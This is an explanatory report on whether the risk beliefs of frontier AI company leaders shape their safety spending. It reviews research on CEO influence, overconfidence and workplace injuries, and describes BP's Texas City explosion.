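# How leaders' personal risk beliefs shape safety investment at frontier AI developers

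## What are a leader's risk beliefs, and how could they reach a safety budget?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable current artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and answer expert questions in fields such as biology and computer security. The same abilities could help someone attack a hospital's computers or design a weapon, and some researchers fear that people could lose control of future systems. A developer can lower these risks by testing models before release, guarding them against theft, paying researchers to study how models go wrong, or delaying a release. These measures take money or time, and a few people at the top of each company have a large say in how much it spends on them.

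Leaders of frontier AI developers differ in how dangerous they say the technology is. The most worried may spend the most on prevention, but there are several steps between a leader's opinion and a company's conduct, and any of them can fail.

### The developers and the people who lead them

Six American companies matter most here. Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as of December 1, 2026, when Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, reported his remarks at an Amazon conference. A brother and sister lead Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board.

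*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the co-founder stepped down as the unit's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet. This change matters when comparing leaders' views on risk with budgets, because Hassabis has not run the unit since August.

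At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traces the company's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to a phone call between the two men. Elon Musk's AI company began as xAI, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk announced that it would be renamed SpaceXSI but had not set a date, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*.

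Microsoft, under chief executive Satya Nadella, is building its own frontier models. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) identifies Ali Farhadi as the leader of the team building them. Mustafa Suleyman was chief executive of Microsoft AI in June, when *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported his views on office jobs.

### Four things that people confuse

A risk belief is how likely and how severe a leader thinks a harm is, whether or not the leader says so. A stated view is what the leader says about risk in public. The two can differ because a chief executive speaks to regulators, investors, recruits and rivals, and a warning that helps with one audience may hurt with another. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing,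 to sound like a normal company. If that is right, a reader who relied on the filing would underestimate how dangerous the founders believe AI is. Outsiders cannot observe beliefs directly, so they have to use stated views as rough evidence.

Risk tolerance is how much risk a leader with a given risk belief accepts in return for a benefit. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman told the Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. Two weeks later, a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page described him as asking the world to accept some "bad things" from AI. The remarks are compatible if the bad things fall short of catastrophe. Both concern how much risk he would accept, not how likely he thinks harm is.

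Overconfidence means judging outcomes, or one's control over them, to be better than the evidence warrants. A low estimate of risk may be correct, so it does not by itself show overconfidence. A leader can believe AI is extremely dangerous in general and still be overconfident about their own company's ability to handle it.

Leaders with the same belief about risk can make different safety decisions if their risk tolerance differs. Suppose Ana and Ben run rival developers, and both put the chance of a disaster from their next model at 5%. Three more months of testing would cut the chance to 3% and cost $2 billion in lost sales. Ana would pay up to $1.5 billion for each percentage point of risk removed, so the two-point reduction is worth $3 billion to her, and she delays the release. Ben would pay at most $0.5 billion a point, so the same reduction is worth only $1 billion to him, and he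 releases the model without the extra testing.

Carla faces the same 5% risk and would pay as much as Ana for each percentage point of risk removed. But she believes, against the evidence, that her engineers have already brought the chance down to 0.5% and that more testing would take it to 0.3%. The delay is worth only $0.3 billion to her, so she releases too. Ben and Carla look the same from outside, but better evidence could change Carla's decision and not Ben's, because he already has it. To stop him, someone would have to overrule him or make him personally lose more in a disaster.

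### Upper echelons theory

Management researchers' standard account of how executives' minds affect companies comes from a 1984 article by Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason, *Upper Echelons*. They observed that top executives face far more information than anyone can absorb, so experience and values filter it in three stages. Executives attend to only part of the situation, notice only some of what is in that part, and interpret what they notice in light of what they already know and care about. They then choose a strategy based on the resulting picture.

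This idea draws partly on a 1958 experiment in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company the same long description of a steel firm and asked what its most important problem was. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. The sample is tiny, and later attempts to reproduce the result had mixed success, but the experiment illustrates the mechanism well. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a former safety researcher and a former advertising executive could read the same worrying test result and see different problems to solve.

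Because executives rarely sit for psychological tests, Hambrick and Mason also proposed that researchers use visible facts such as age, education and career history as substitutes for direct measures of how executives think. These substitutes are crude, since two people with near-identical careers in machine learning can hold opposite beliefs about its dangers.

A second difficulty is establishing the direction of causation. If companies with worried leaders do spend more on safety, the leaders may have caused the spending, or a cautious board may have picked a worried leader because it already intended to spend more. At a young company, the founders and first employees may have chosen one another for their shared beliefs, which would make it hard to separate the chief executive's influence from everyone else's.

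### When a leader's beliefs can show

Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added a condition to the theory in 1987, arguing that executives matter to the extent that they have managerial discretion, which here means how free law, owners, rivals and money leave a leader to act on personal views. Where discretion is low, very different leaders will do much the same thing. They tested the idea in 1990 on 100 companies in computers, chemicals and natural-gas distribution. Top teams with long service tended to stick to existing strategies and stay close to industry norms, and the link was strongest where managers had the most discretion, as in computers.

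Legal form and founder control both give leaders of an AI developer more discretion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. These directors can more easily defend a safety measure that lowers profit. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to co-found a public benefit corporation, gave a similar reason for working outside a public company. Nolan reported him saying that it leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Founder control means voting or appointment rights that let founders decide company matters against other shareholders. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*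 (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this arrangement with those at Meta and at Musk's companies.

Other people's power reduces a leader's discretion over safety. Kavukcuoglu has a superior, Pichai, in a sense that Altman and Dario Amodei do not. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the company, and a committee of the foundation can veto decisions affecting safety, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers also have power because rivals will hire them. Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. A leader whose safety policy strikes staff as too strict or too lax may lose the people needed to carry it out.

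Competition is probably the tightest limit on a leader's discretion. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman as saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. In effect, he is claiming a lot of discretion. Anthropic's filing suggests its leaders have less, since Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

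A company's finances can make it easier or harder to delay a model. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash in Anthropic's filing, a reserve that few companies have ever had. But Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure in the same filing, about three times the cash. That rent is due whether or not a model goes on sale, so a long delay becomes harder to afford. Zuckerberg is in a similar position at Meta. He controls the votes, but his chief financial officer still warned that failure of the AI effort would be "very, very bad in financial terms", Witman reports.

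Discretion therefore depends on the decision as well as on the company. A founder with a majority of votes can probably hire fifty more safety researchers without asking anyone. The same founder may have very little freedom to hold back a finished model for six months while competitors sell theirs. If upper echelons theory is right, leaders' beliefs should show more clearly in decisions like hiring, which costs the company less than a delayed release.

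### From belief to harm

Other people have to act before a leader's worry can prevent an accident, even if the leader has wide discretion. Five links connect the leader's belief to a real-world result.

1. Belief affects priorities when the leader ranks safety against revenue, growth and speed. The link breaks if the leader thinks caution is useless, for instance because a rival would build the same system anyway.

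2. Priorities affect the budget and staffing when the leader commits resources. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and delay that a company accepts in order to reduce harm. Delay belongs in the definition although no line in the accounts records it. Earlier promises can break this link: if customers have already paid for most of the company's chips, safety researchers may get few of them whatever the leader prefers.

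3. Budgets and staffing send signals to managers, who also watch what the leader asks about, rewards and lets pass. The result is the safety climate, employees' shared perception of how much safety counts against other goals. Researchers measure it by survey, a method that Dov Zohar introduced in 1980 with a study of Israeli factories. A bonus for launching on time can undo the signal that a larger safety team was supposed to send.

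4. Signals affect daily practice when managers and engineers change what they do. Safety practice covers what a company does about risk, such as testing, publishing results or holding back a model. Many developers write part of it down in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. Much of the rest depends on safety culture, the shared values and habits that decide how an organisation treats danger. Culture is slower to change than climate and harder to capture in a questionnaire. Time pressure is a common cause of failure here, as when testers who need three weeks get three days.

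5. Practice affects harm if it addresses the right danger. Engineers use the term process safety for the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions, as opposed to everyday injuries. A factory can reduce cuts and falls year after year while its pressure valves corrode. By the same logic, an AI developer could become very good at preventing rude or embarrassing answers and remain unprepared for a model that helps to make a weapon. Misdirected effort breaks the link, and because the accidents in question are rare, years may pass before anyone notices.

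Safety work can also influence a leader's beliefs, since a frightening test result may change the leader's mind. Separately, a regulator can impose a practice on a company whose leader sees no need for it.

The more links there are between a leader's belief and an outcome, the harder it is to detect the belief's influence. As a purely hypothetical example, if each stage has a correlation of 0.7 with the next, the relationships are linear, and belief affects the outcome only through these stages, then the correlation between belief and budget, two links apart, is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Between belief and harm, five links apart, it is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17. With only half a dozen companies to compare, nobody could tell a correlation of 0.17 from chance, and even 0.49 would be difficult. Researchers are therefore most likely to detect AI leaders' influence on budgets and staffing,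 near the start of the chain, but these are also the furthest from the harm that the spending is meant to prevent.

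## Do some chief executives run safer companies than others?

Half a dozen AI developers are too few for a statistical comparison of their leaders, so the evidence comes from older industries. Thousands of American companies have changed chief executives over the past few decades, and the government has collected injury reports from many of their factories and warehouses. Studies combining these records suggest that workers get hurt less often under some chief executives than under others, but they disagree about whether an overconfident chief executive makes a company safer or more dangerous.

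### How much does the person at the top matter?

A company's conduct depends on its industry, its history and the state of the economy as well as on its leader. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) separated the leader's influence from the company's by following managers who changed jobs. If a manager's first company borrows heavily, and the second starts to do so after the manager arrives, the manager is probably responsible. They studied just over 500 top executives who spent at least three years at each of two or more large US companies between 1969 and 1999. For each company and year, they predicted a decision, such as how much to borrow, from the company's usual behaviour, its finances and the year. They then measured how much the prediction improved when they included which executives worked there.

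They measured the improvement in adjusted R-squared, the share of variation that a model explains after correcting for its number of variables. The average gain was a little over four percentage points, with about 11 points for the number of companies bought, 5 for research spending and only 2 for borrowing. Individual executives could still make a large difference. One in the top quarter raised the return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) by about three percentage points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

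Bertrand and Schoar checked whether the second company was already changing before the new executive came. They pretended that each executive had arrived three years early, and the link between the two companies almost disappeared, so most of the change came after the real arrival. They do not claim that the executives caused the change, because boards do not pick executives at random. A board that has decided to expand may look for someone with a record of buying companies.

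Many of these executives were finance chiefs or heads of divisions. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers and found that the other managers had smaller but still important effects.

In related work, researchers estimate how much of the variation in companies' profits depends on who the chief executive is. They call this share the CEO effect, and their estimates have usually been near 15%. They first explain as much of the variation as they can by year, industry and company, then attribute to the chief executive any remaining variation that coincides with changes of leader.

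In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) objected that luck can also coincide with changes of leader. If leaders made no difference and each year's profit were the roll of a die, some chief executives would still average 2 over a four-year term and others 5, and the method would count the difference as a CEO effect. Fitza measured this error by running the same analysis on random numbers instead of real profits. The random numbers produced a CEO effect of 13.3%, although the true effect was zero, compared with 17.7% for real profits. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points clearly exceeded chance.

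Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated both analyses and got similar figures, 18.0% with real profits and 11.0% with random ones. But they argued that Fitza had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Their data covered 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the model had 2,228 extra numbers that could be adjusted to fit the profits. In random data, each of these should account for about one part in 20,348 (the number of company-years) of the variation in profits, so the expected total is 11%.

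Fitza subtracted the whole chance figure from the real result. But real profits are only partly luck, so the same 2,228 numbers reflect less luck in the real data than in the random data. Adjusted R-squared allows for this and gives a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and 0.0% in the random data. A second technique, which accounts for how chief executives are grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8% and 0.1%.

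Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that the effect is mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about luck. Quigley and Graffin used random numbers that changed independently every year, whereas real luck can last. A drug company whose main rival withdraws a product may have five good years in a row, whoever runs it. Quigley and Graffin seem right about the subtraction, but their correction cannot remove long runs of luck. Estimates of the effect from about 5% to 22% remain defensible.

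Leaders' decisions also affect profit only indirectly. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, therefore studied corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that benefit people other than the owners. They reasoned that companies adopt such policies deliberately, so chance should affect them less than it affects profit. They found that chief executives accounted for about 30% of the variation in these policies.

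This technique differs from the ones above, so the result may not mean that leaders have more influence over voluntary policies than over profit. It compares each chief executive with the previous one and tends to give higher figures. In earlier work, it gave 38.5% for return on assets. Wernicke and colleagues also found a larger effect on responsible activities than on irresponsible ones. Leaders may therefore differ more in the good causes they take up than in the harm they allow, and most safety work is about preventing harm.

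### How researchers measure overconfidence

Researchers judge how overconfident executives are by what the executives do with their own money. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate introduced the method in a 2005 article on corporate investment.

Stock options give a chief executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, say $10 each, once the options vest after a waiting period. If the shares then trade at $40, the executive can buy at $10, sell at $40 and keep $30 per share. Executives have a strong reason to spread their risk by cashing in and investing elsewhere, because their salary, reputation and other shares all depend on the same company. An executive who keeps the options is betting that the share price will rise a good deal further, and Malmendier and Tate treated repeated bets of this kind as a sign of overconfidence.

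*Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2021) measures the bet by dividing the gain per option by the share price. In the example this is $30 / $40, or 0.75. The paper also uses a yes-or-no measure, which counts a chief executive as overconfident if he or she has at least twice held on to vested options that were 67% or more "in the money", meaning that using them would bring a profit. The label applies from the first occasion and is permanent. About 19% of the company-years in the data have a chief executive labelled overconfident.

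Executives may keep options for other reasons. They may know something good about the company that investors do not. Malmendier and Tate tested this by checking whether executives gained from waiting, and on average they did not. Some may want to postpone a tax bill, or fear that investors would take a sale as bad news. Others may enjoy risk and would make the same bet even with accurate beliefs, like Ben in the earlier example of the three developers and unlike Carla, whose beliefs were wrong.

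The method can also miss overconfident people. Options pay no dividends, so even a very confident executive may convert them into shares to collect dividends. Rik Sen and Robert Tumarkin raised this objection, and Banerjee and colleagues respond by also testing whether executives keep the shares afterwards.

A harder problem is that options become valuable only if the share price has risen. The average confidence score in Banerjee and colleagues' data fell from 0.33 in 2007 to 0.17 in 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Executives may have lost some faith in themselves that year, but the crash in share prices would have lowered the score anyway. Comparing companies within the same year removes the effect of general market movements, but not of a company's own success. Successful companies can afford new machines and experienced staff, so researchers could credit the chief executive's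 personality for a good safety record that was due to money.

### More injuries or fewer accidents?

Overconfidence in a leader could make a company more or less safe. A leader who underestimates danger may see little point in guarding against it. But one who overestimates what investments will earn may buy more new equipment, which tends to break less often and have better safety features.

Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates under overconfident chief executives. The link was stronger at companies where headquarters made more of the decisions and employee turnover was higher, and weaker at those with strong unions or more effective corporate governance. Further tests suggested that heavier workloads and a poor safety culture explained the link. If the leader is the cause, one would expect the link to be stronger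 where headquarters makes more of the decisions, because one person's bias should do the most damage where few others take part.

Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer accidents under overconfident chief executives than under others in the same industry and year. They studied about 20,700 company-years from 1994 to 2015. Using the yes-or-no measure of overconfidence, they report about 2.4% fewer accidents and about 1.3% fewer accidents per employee.

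The 2.4% fall is in one plus the number of accidents. The researchers analysed the logarithm of that sum because most companies had no accident in a given year and the average was 0.29. For an average company, the fall is about 0.03 accidents, or roughly a tenth. A model designed for counts implied about 55% fewer accidents. Both results are reductions, but the size depends heavily on the statistical method. The paper's introduction also mentions reductions of 14 and 19 percentage points at companies short of cash or credit, but these figures do not match its tables.

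The table below shows how the result varies between groups of companies, again as the change in one plus the number of accidents.

| Companies | Change under an overconfident chief executive |
|---|---|
| Accident-prone industries | −4.4% |
| Other industries | −0.4% (could be chance) |
| Lower free cash flow | −2.9% |
| Highest free cash flow | −0.3% (could be chance) |
| Credit rating of BBB or below | −3.6% |
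| Credit rating above BBB | −2.6% (weak evidence) |

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern by investment. When money is tight, most chief executives put off replacing old equipment, but overconfident ones expect high returns and keep buying. The difference disappears when money is plentiful, because everyone buys. Earlier research cited by Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) in *Leading safely* gives some outside support to the idea that tight finances harm workers. It found that a moderate fall in a company's debt went with about 5.6% fewer injuries.

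The rest of the explanation is less convincing. The "short of cash" group contains every company outside the top quarter for free cash flow, many of which had no trouble paying for equipment. The gap between the two credit groups is small enough to be chance. Malmendier and Tate's original study found nearly the reverse, that overconfident chief executives invested more when their companies had plenty of cash and cut back when they would have had to raise money from outside.

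The accident figures also cast doubt on spending as the explanation. In the main analysis, companies with more capital spending relative to sales had more accidents. This may be because heavy industry has a lot of dangerous machinery, but it is hardly evidence that buying equipment prevents accidents. Among companies with similar capital and research spending, those with overconfident chief executives still had fewer accidents. If spending were the main reason, most of that difference should have disappeared. Banerjee and colleagues report separate tests in which spending accounts for part of the effect, but their explanation could still be wrong even if these companies do have fewer accidents.

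### What could explain the conflict?

Several differences between the two studies might explain their opposite results, and most of these can be tested using Banerjee and colleagues' checks.

The result probably doesn't depend on how Banerjee and colleagues measured overconfidence. They also counted how often newspapers described a chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious", and tested whether executives kept their shares. By both measures, companies with more confident leaders had fewer accidents. Company success doesn't seem to explain the result either, because it held when they compared companies of similar size and stock-market valuation in the same industry and year.

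The difference in the years studied matters more, and can explain part of the disagreement but not all of it. Chen and colleagues used injury records from a survey by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. OSHA changed its reporting rules in 2002 and ended the survey after 2011 for lack of money, so researchers generally treat only those ten years as comparable. Banerjee and colleagues' data begin eight years earlier. When they looked only at the years after a 2002 reform of corporate governance, the average safety benefit of an overconfident chief executive shrank. In less dangerous industries it reversed, and companies with such leaders had about 0.8% more accidents. In accident-prone industries, companies with such leaders still had nearly 4% fewer.

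The mix of industries makes the puzzle harder to solve. OSHA's survey leaves out low-hazard businesses such as banks, while Banerjee and colleagues include safer industries. But the benefit they find is largest in dangerous industries, where Chen and colleagues should have the most data.

The two studies also adjust for company size differently. One uses OSHA's rate, which divides injuries by hours worked, while Banerjee and colleagues divide accidents by the number of employees. If overconfident leaders make people work longer hours, accidents per employee should rise faster than accidents per hour. These leaders should then look worse in Banerjee and colleagues' study than in the other one, but they look better.

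The most likely remaining explanation is that the two studies counted different events. An injury rate covers everything from a strained back to a lost hand. Banerjee and colleagues took their accident counts from what they call right-to-know data, without specifying which events qualify. The best-known US right-to-know law, passed in 1986, concerns hazardous chemicals. If the counts come from reports under that law, many of the accidents may be leaks and spills in which nobody got hurt. An overconfident leader could then prevent leaks by installing new pipes and valves while also overworking staff, causing more strained backs and cut hands, and both studies would be right.

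That possibility matters for AI because a chemical leak resembles the accidents people fear from AI more than a strained back does. But it is only a guess about the data, and the finding itself needs confirmation. Chen and colleagues' article has passed peer review, while Banerjee and colleagues' was still a working paper in 2021, three years after its first version.

Research on other kinds of harm mostly agrees with Chen and colleagues. The World Economic Forum's *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society* (2016) describes a study of 3,478 chief executives at 2,138 US companies, which also measured overconfidence from stock options. Companies with more confident leaders invested less in activities that benefit society. Heriot-Watt University's *Over confidence in finance bosses leads to environmental rule breaking* reports that companies with overconfident chief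 financial officers had more environmental violations. Overconfidence looks more likely to harm safety than to help it, but the evidence is not strong.

The two injury studies disagree about whether overconfident leaders make companies safer, but both suggest that a leader's confidence matters less when employees have power of their own. Chen and colleagues found that strong unions reduced the harm from overconfident leaders. Banerjee and colleagues found that strong unions cancelled the benefit, with overconfident leaders having about 2.6% fewer accidents where unions were weak and about 1% more where they were strong. This pattern fits the idea of managerial discretion from the previous section.

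### Childhood disasters, caution and broad careers

Michel Magnan of Concordia University and his co-authors studied whether chief executives who experienced natural disasters as children run safer companies. Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?* (2026) reports that they identified the counties where more than 500 chief executives of large US companies had lived between the ages of five and 15, then matched those counties to records of floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. In Claims Journal in February 2026, the researchers explain that they classed the tenth of chief executives exposed to the most disaster damage as having had a traumatic experience. Between 2002 and 2011, those executives' companies had about 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies.

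The gap was widest where chief executives had more power relative to their boards, where unions were weak and where the company was under pressure to meet profit targets. Magnan thinks a weak chief executive gives way when the board complains about the cost of safety, while a powerful one who believes in safety will "charge ahead anyway". Companies led by disaster survivors were also more likely to invest in health and safety programmes and to ease excessive workloads. The researchers found no sign that these leaders were simply more averse to risk, and suggest that early hardship made them more concerned for others.

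A childhood flood is better evidence than a stock option in one respect, because it happened decades before the executive took charge, so the company's safety record cannot have caused it. But a tenth of 500 is only about 50 people, and those who grew up where hurricanes are common may differ from others in ways unrelated to trauma, so the 24% is best treated as a promising first estimate.

Psychologists distinguish between a promotion focus, which makes people sensitive to possible gains, and a prevention focus, which makes them sensitive to losses and harm. In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) studied companies in the S&P 500 share index from 2002 to 2011 and found fewer injuries under prevention-focused chief executives. They argue that promotion-focused leaders impose aggressive workloads.

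When stock analysts downgraded a company, prevention focus protected workers less, apparently because the leader's worry shifted to disappointing shareholders. This suggests that financial pressure may draw a cautious leader's attention away from safety. When the market offered plenty of room to grow, promotion focus was associated with even more injuries. That is a warning for AI developers, which operate in one of the fastest-growing markets in the world.

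Zhang and colleagues studied whether chief executives with varied careers run safer companies. They scored chief executives on how many positions, companies and industries they had worked in, and on whether they had run another company or worked for a conglomerate. They classed those who scored above the yearly median as generalists. Using OSHA's injury rate, they found that the average workplace had 7.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Workplaces under generalists had about one fewer, a difference of 12.7%.

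The gap was larger at companies with tight finances or intense competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generalists hire more carefully, keep workloads down and get better information from inside the company. Their data cover 64,530 workplace-years but only 4,969 company-years, and all of a company's sites share one chief executive. The result also holds when the data are analysed by company-year. They note an exception relevant here, Elon Musk, a well-known generalist whose company SpaceX has faced scrutiny over its safety record. An average across hundreds of companies is weak evidence about any one leader.

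O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and colleagues, in *Are Employees Safer When the CEO Looks Greedy?*, found that workplaces were safer under chief executives whom others perceive as greedy. Their explanation is that these leaders know the public would judge them harshly after an accident. A leader who has little personal concern about a hazard might therefore still spend money to prevent it.

The makeup of the wider leadership may also matter. In *Do Women Executives Make Workplaces Safer?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues found fewer safety violations at companies with more women executives, and workload again partly explained the difference.

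These studies support one another less than their number suggests. Several use the same OSHA figures for many of the same large companies in the same ten years. If researchers test enough traits against the same injury data, some will appear to matter by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those results than findings of no effect. The traits may also overlap, since a prevention-focused chief executive could also be a generalist who grew up in a flood zone.

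The most consistent finding concerns workload, which comes up in the research on overconfidence, promotion focus, childhood disasters, generalists and women executives. Leaders seem to affect injuries at least partly through how hard they make people work, and a board or regulator can observe workload more easily than personality.

### How far do these findings apply to AI developers?

None of these studies measured what a chief executive believed about a particular hazard. The option measure reflects a belief about the share price, and someone can be too hopeful about the share price while worrying a great deal about explosions. Prevention focus comes closer, but it is a general sensitivity to loss, and a leader with it might worry mostly about lawsuits. The statements of AI leaders concern specific dangers, such as losing control of a powerful system. The injury studies therefore give some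 reason to think that it matters who leads an AI developer, but much less reason to think that a leader's opinion about one danger will predict what the company does about it.

Injuries are also far more common than catastrophes. The average company in Zhang and colleagues' data had 5.6 cases a year per 100 full-time workers, so a manager who neglects safety soon sees the result, and researchers have plenty to count. If each company instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe every year, the 4,969 company-years would contain about five. Giving every company a leader who cut that risk by 24% would prevent only about one of them, and no statistical test could tell that from luck. Companies also file the injury reports themselves, so a leader who discourages staff from reporting can appear safe. The history of chemicals, mining and airlines is better evidence on whether a low injury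 rate goes with a low risk of disaster.

Boards choose chief executives to suit the company, so the direction of causation is uncertain here too. Researchers try to address this by studying changes of leader. Banerjee and colleagues found about 6% fewer accidents after an overconfident chief executive replaced one who was not overconfident. They did not use the opposite change, because equipment bought by the old leader would continue to prevent accidents for years. Zhang and colleagues matched companies that changed the type of leader with similar companies that did not, but they had only 24 pairs for switches to a generalist and 33 for switches away from one.

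At AI developers still run by their founders, no board chose the leader to fit an existing company, but the founders' influence is still hard to separate from that of the early staff. A leader's traits could help predict how a developer will behave even if the cause lies elsewhere in the company. But anyone who hopes to make a developer safer by replacing its leader needs to know whether the leader is the cause.

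## What do chemicals, mining and airlines show about leaders and accidents?

Chief executives rarely do hazardous work themselves, so any effect they have on safety must come through other people. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, traced this influence through the ranks of 54 organisations by surveying 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 front-line workers. Their study covers everyday injuries. Explosions and crashes are too rare to study through surveys, so the evidence on those comes mostly from investigations of single disasters and, for airlines, from decades of accident records.

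### How a leader's commitment travels

The organisations were all in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. They had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43% were in the public sector, which includes health care (Tucker and Germain, 2017, *New Research*).

In a study by Tucker and colleagues, senior managers described how much priority the chief executive gave safety, for example when setting production schedules or deciding how much power to give safety staff. Supervisors rated the safety climate of the whole organisation. Workers rated how much their supervisors supported safety and reported their own injuries. Where the chief executive had created a strong safety climate within the top team, supervisors tended to report a stronger climate across the organisation. Workers there reported more support from supervisors, and workers with more support reported fewer injuries. The researchers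 explain the pattern by social learning, people's tendency to copy those with power and status.

*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports simple correlations from up to 65 organisations in the wider project. The chief executive's commitment to safety, rated by senior managers, correlated at 0.63 with top management's commitment, rated by employees. It correlated at 0.42 with supervisors' commitment and at −0.33 with injuries serious enough to require time off work. The correlations weaken with each step away from the chief executive, much as in the hypothetical chain in the first section. The last figure means that the chief executive's commitment statistically accounts for about 11% of the variation in these injuries between organisations.

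Top management's commitment had a stronger correlation with the same injuries, −0.54, but employees both rated that commitment and reported the injuries, and an injured employee may judge managers more harshly. The smaller correlation for the chief executive is more trustworthy because the people who rated the chief executive were not the ones reporting injuries. In a larger set of 102 organisations, minor injuries showed no clear link with anyone's commitment, which surprised Tucker. One possible reason is that workers report more small injuries when they think their managers want to know.

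A survey taken at one time cannot show that a leader's commitment came before a low injury rate. A lucky period with few injuries may convince everyone that the boss cares about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. The type of work could also explain part of the pattern, since an office can have both a relaxed, supportive boss and very few accidents.

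The organisations had also volunteered to take part, and many of their leaders had signed a public safety charter. In one phase the researchers posted about 1,000 invitations to organisations that had not signed, and about 1% responded. A chief executive who resents safety rules is unlikely to volunteer for a safety survey, so the study provides little evidence about the worst leaders.

### The explosion at Texas City

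BP's leaders had publicly committed the oil company to safety, with the stated goal of "no accidents, no harm to people". After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, chief executive John Browne told staff that the company would learn from them. In 2004 he approved a company-wide driving standard because vehicle accidents killed more of BP's workers than anything else. BP's injury rates were better than the industry average and still improving, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel.

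On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted part of a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours and let none out. The tower's level gauge measured only the bottom nine feet. Shortly after 1 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet, and a separate alarm failed to sound.

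The tower overflowed into a drum of 1950s design whose stack opened straight into the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which the engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

The Texas City refinery had been short of money for years. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* attributes the order to Browne himself. The head of one refinery considered the cut unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, and its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% in a year. The central training staff eventually shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which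 burns escaping vapour safely, but managers chose a cheaper option. In late 2004 BP's refining leadership asked for another 25% cut, and the head of Texas City got less than half of it reversed.

Warnings reached senior people. London executives saw a 2002 study that raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found that they were unusually afraid of a catastrophe, and that some workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

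He could say this because he was talking about injuries, which are a poor guide to process safety. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 injuries a year, and its yearly chance of a major explosion rises from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The refinery has become 20 times more likely to explode, but next year's injury count will most likely be about the same.

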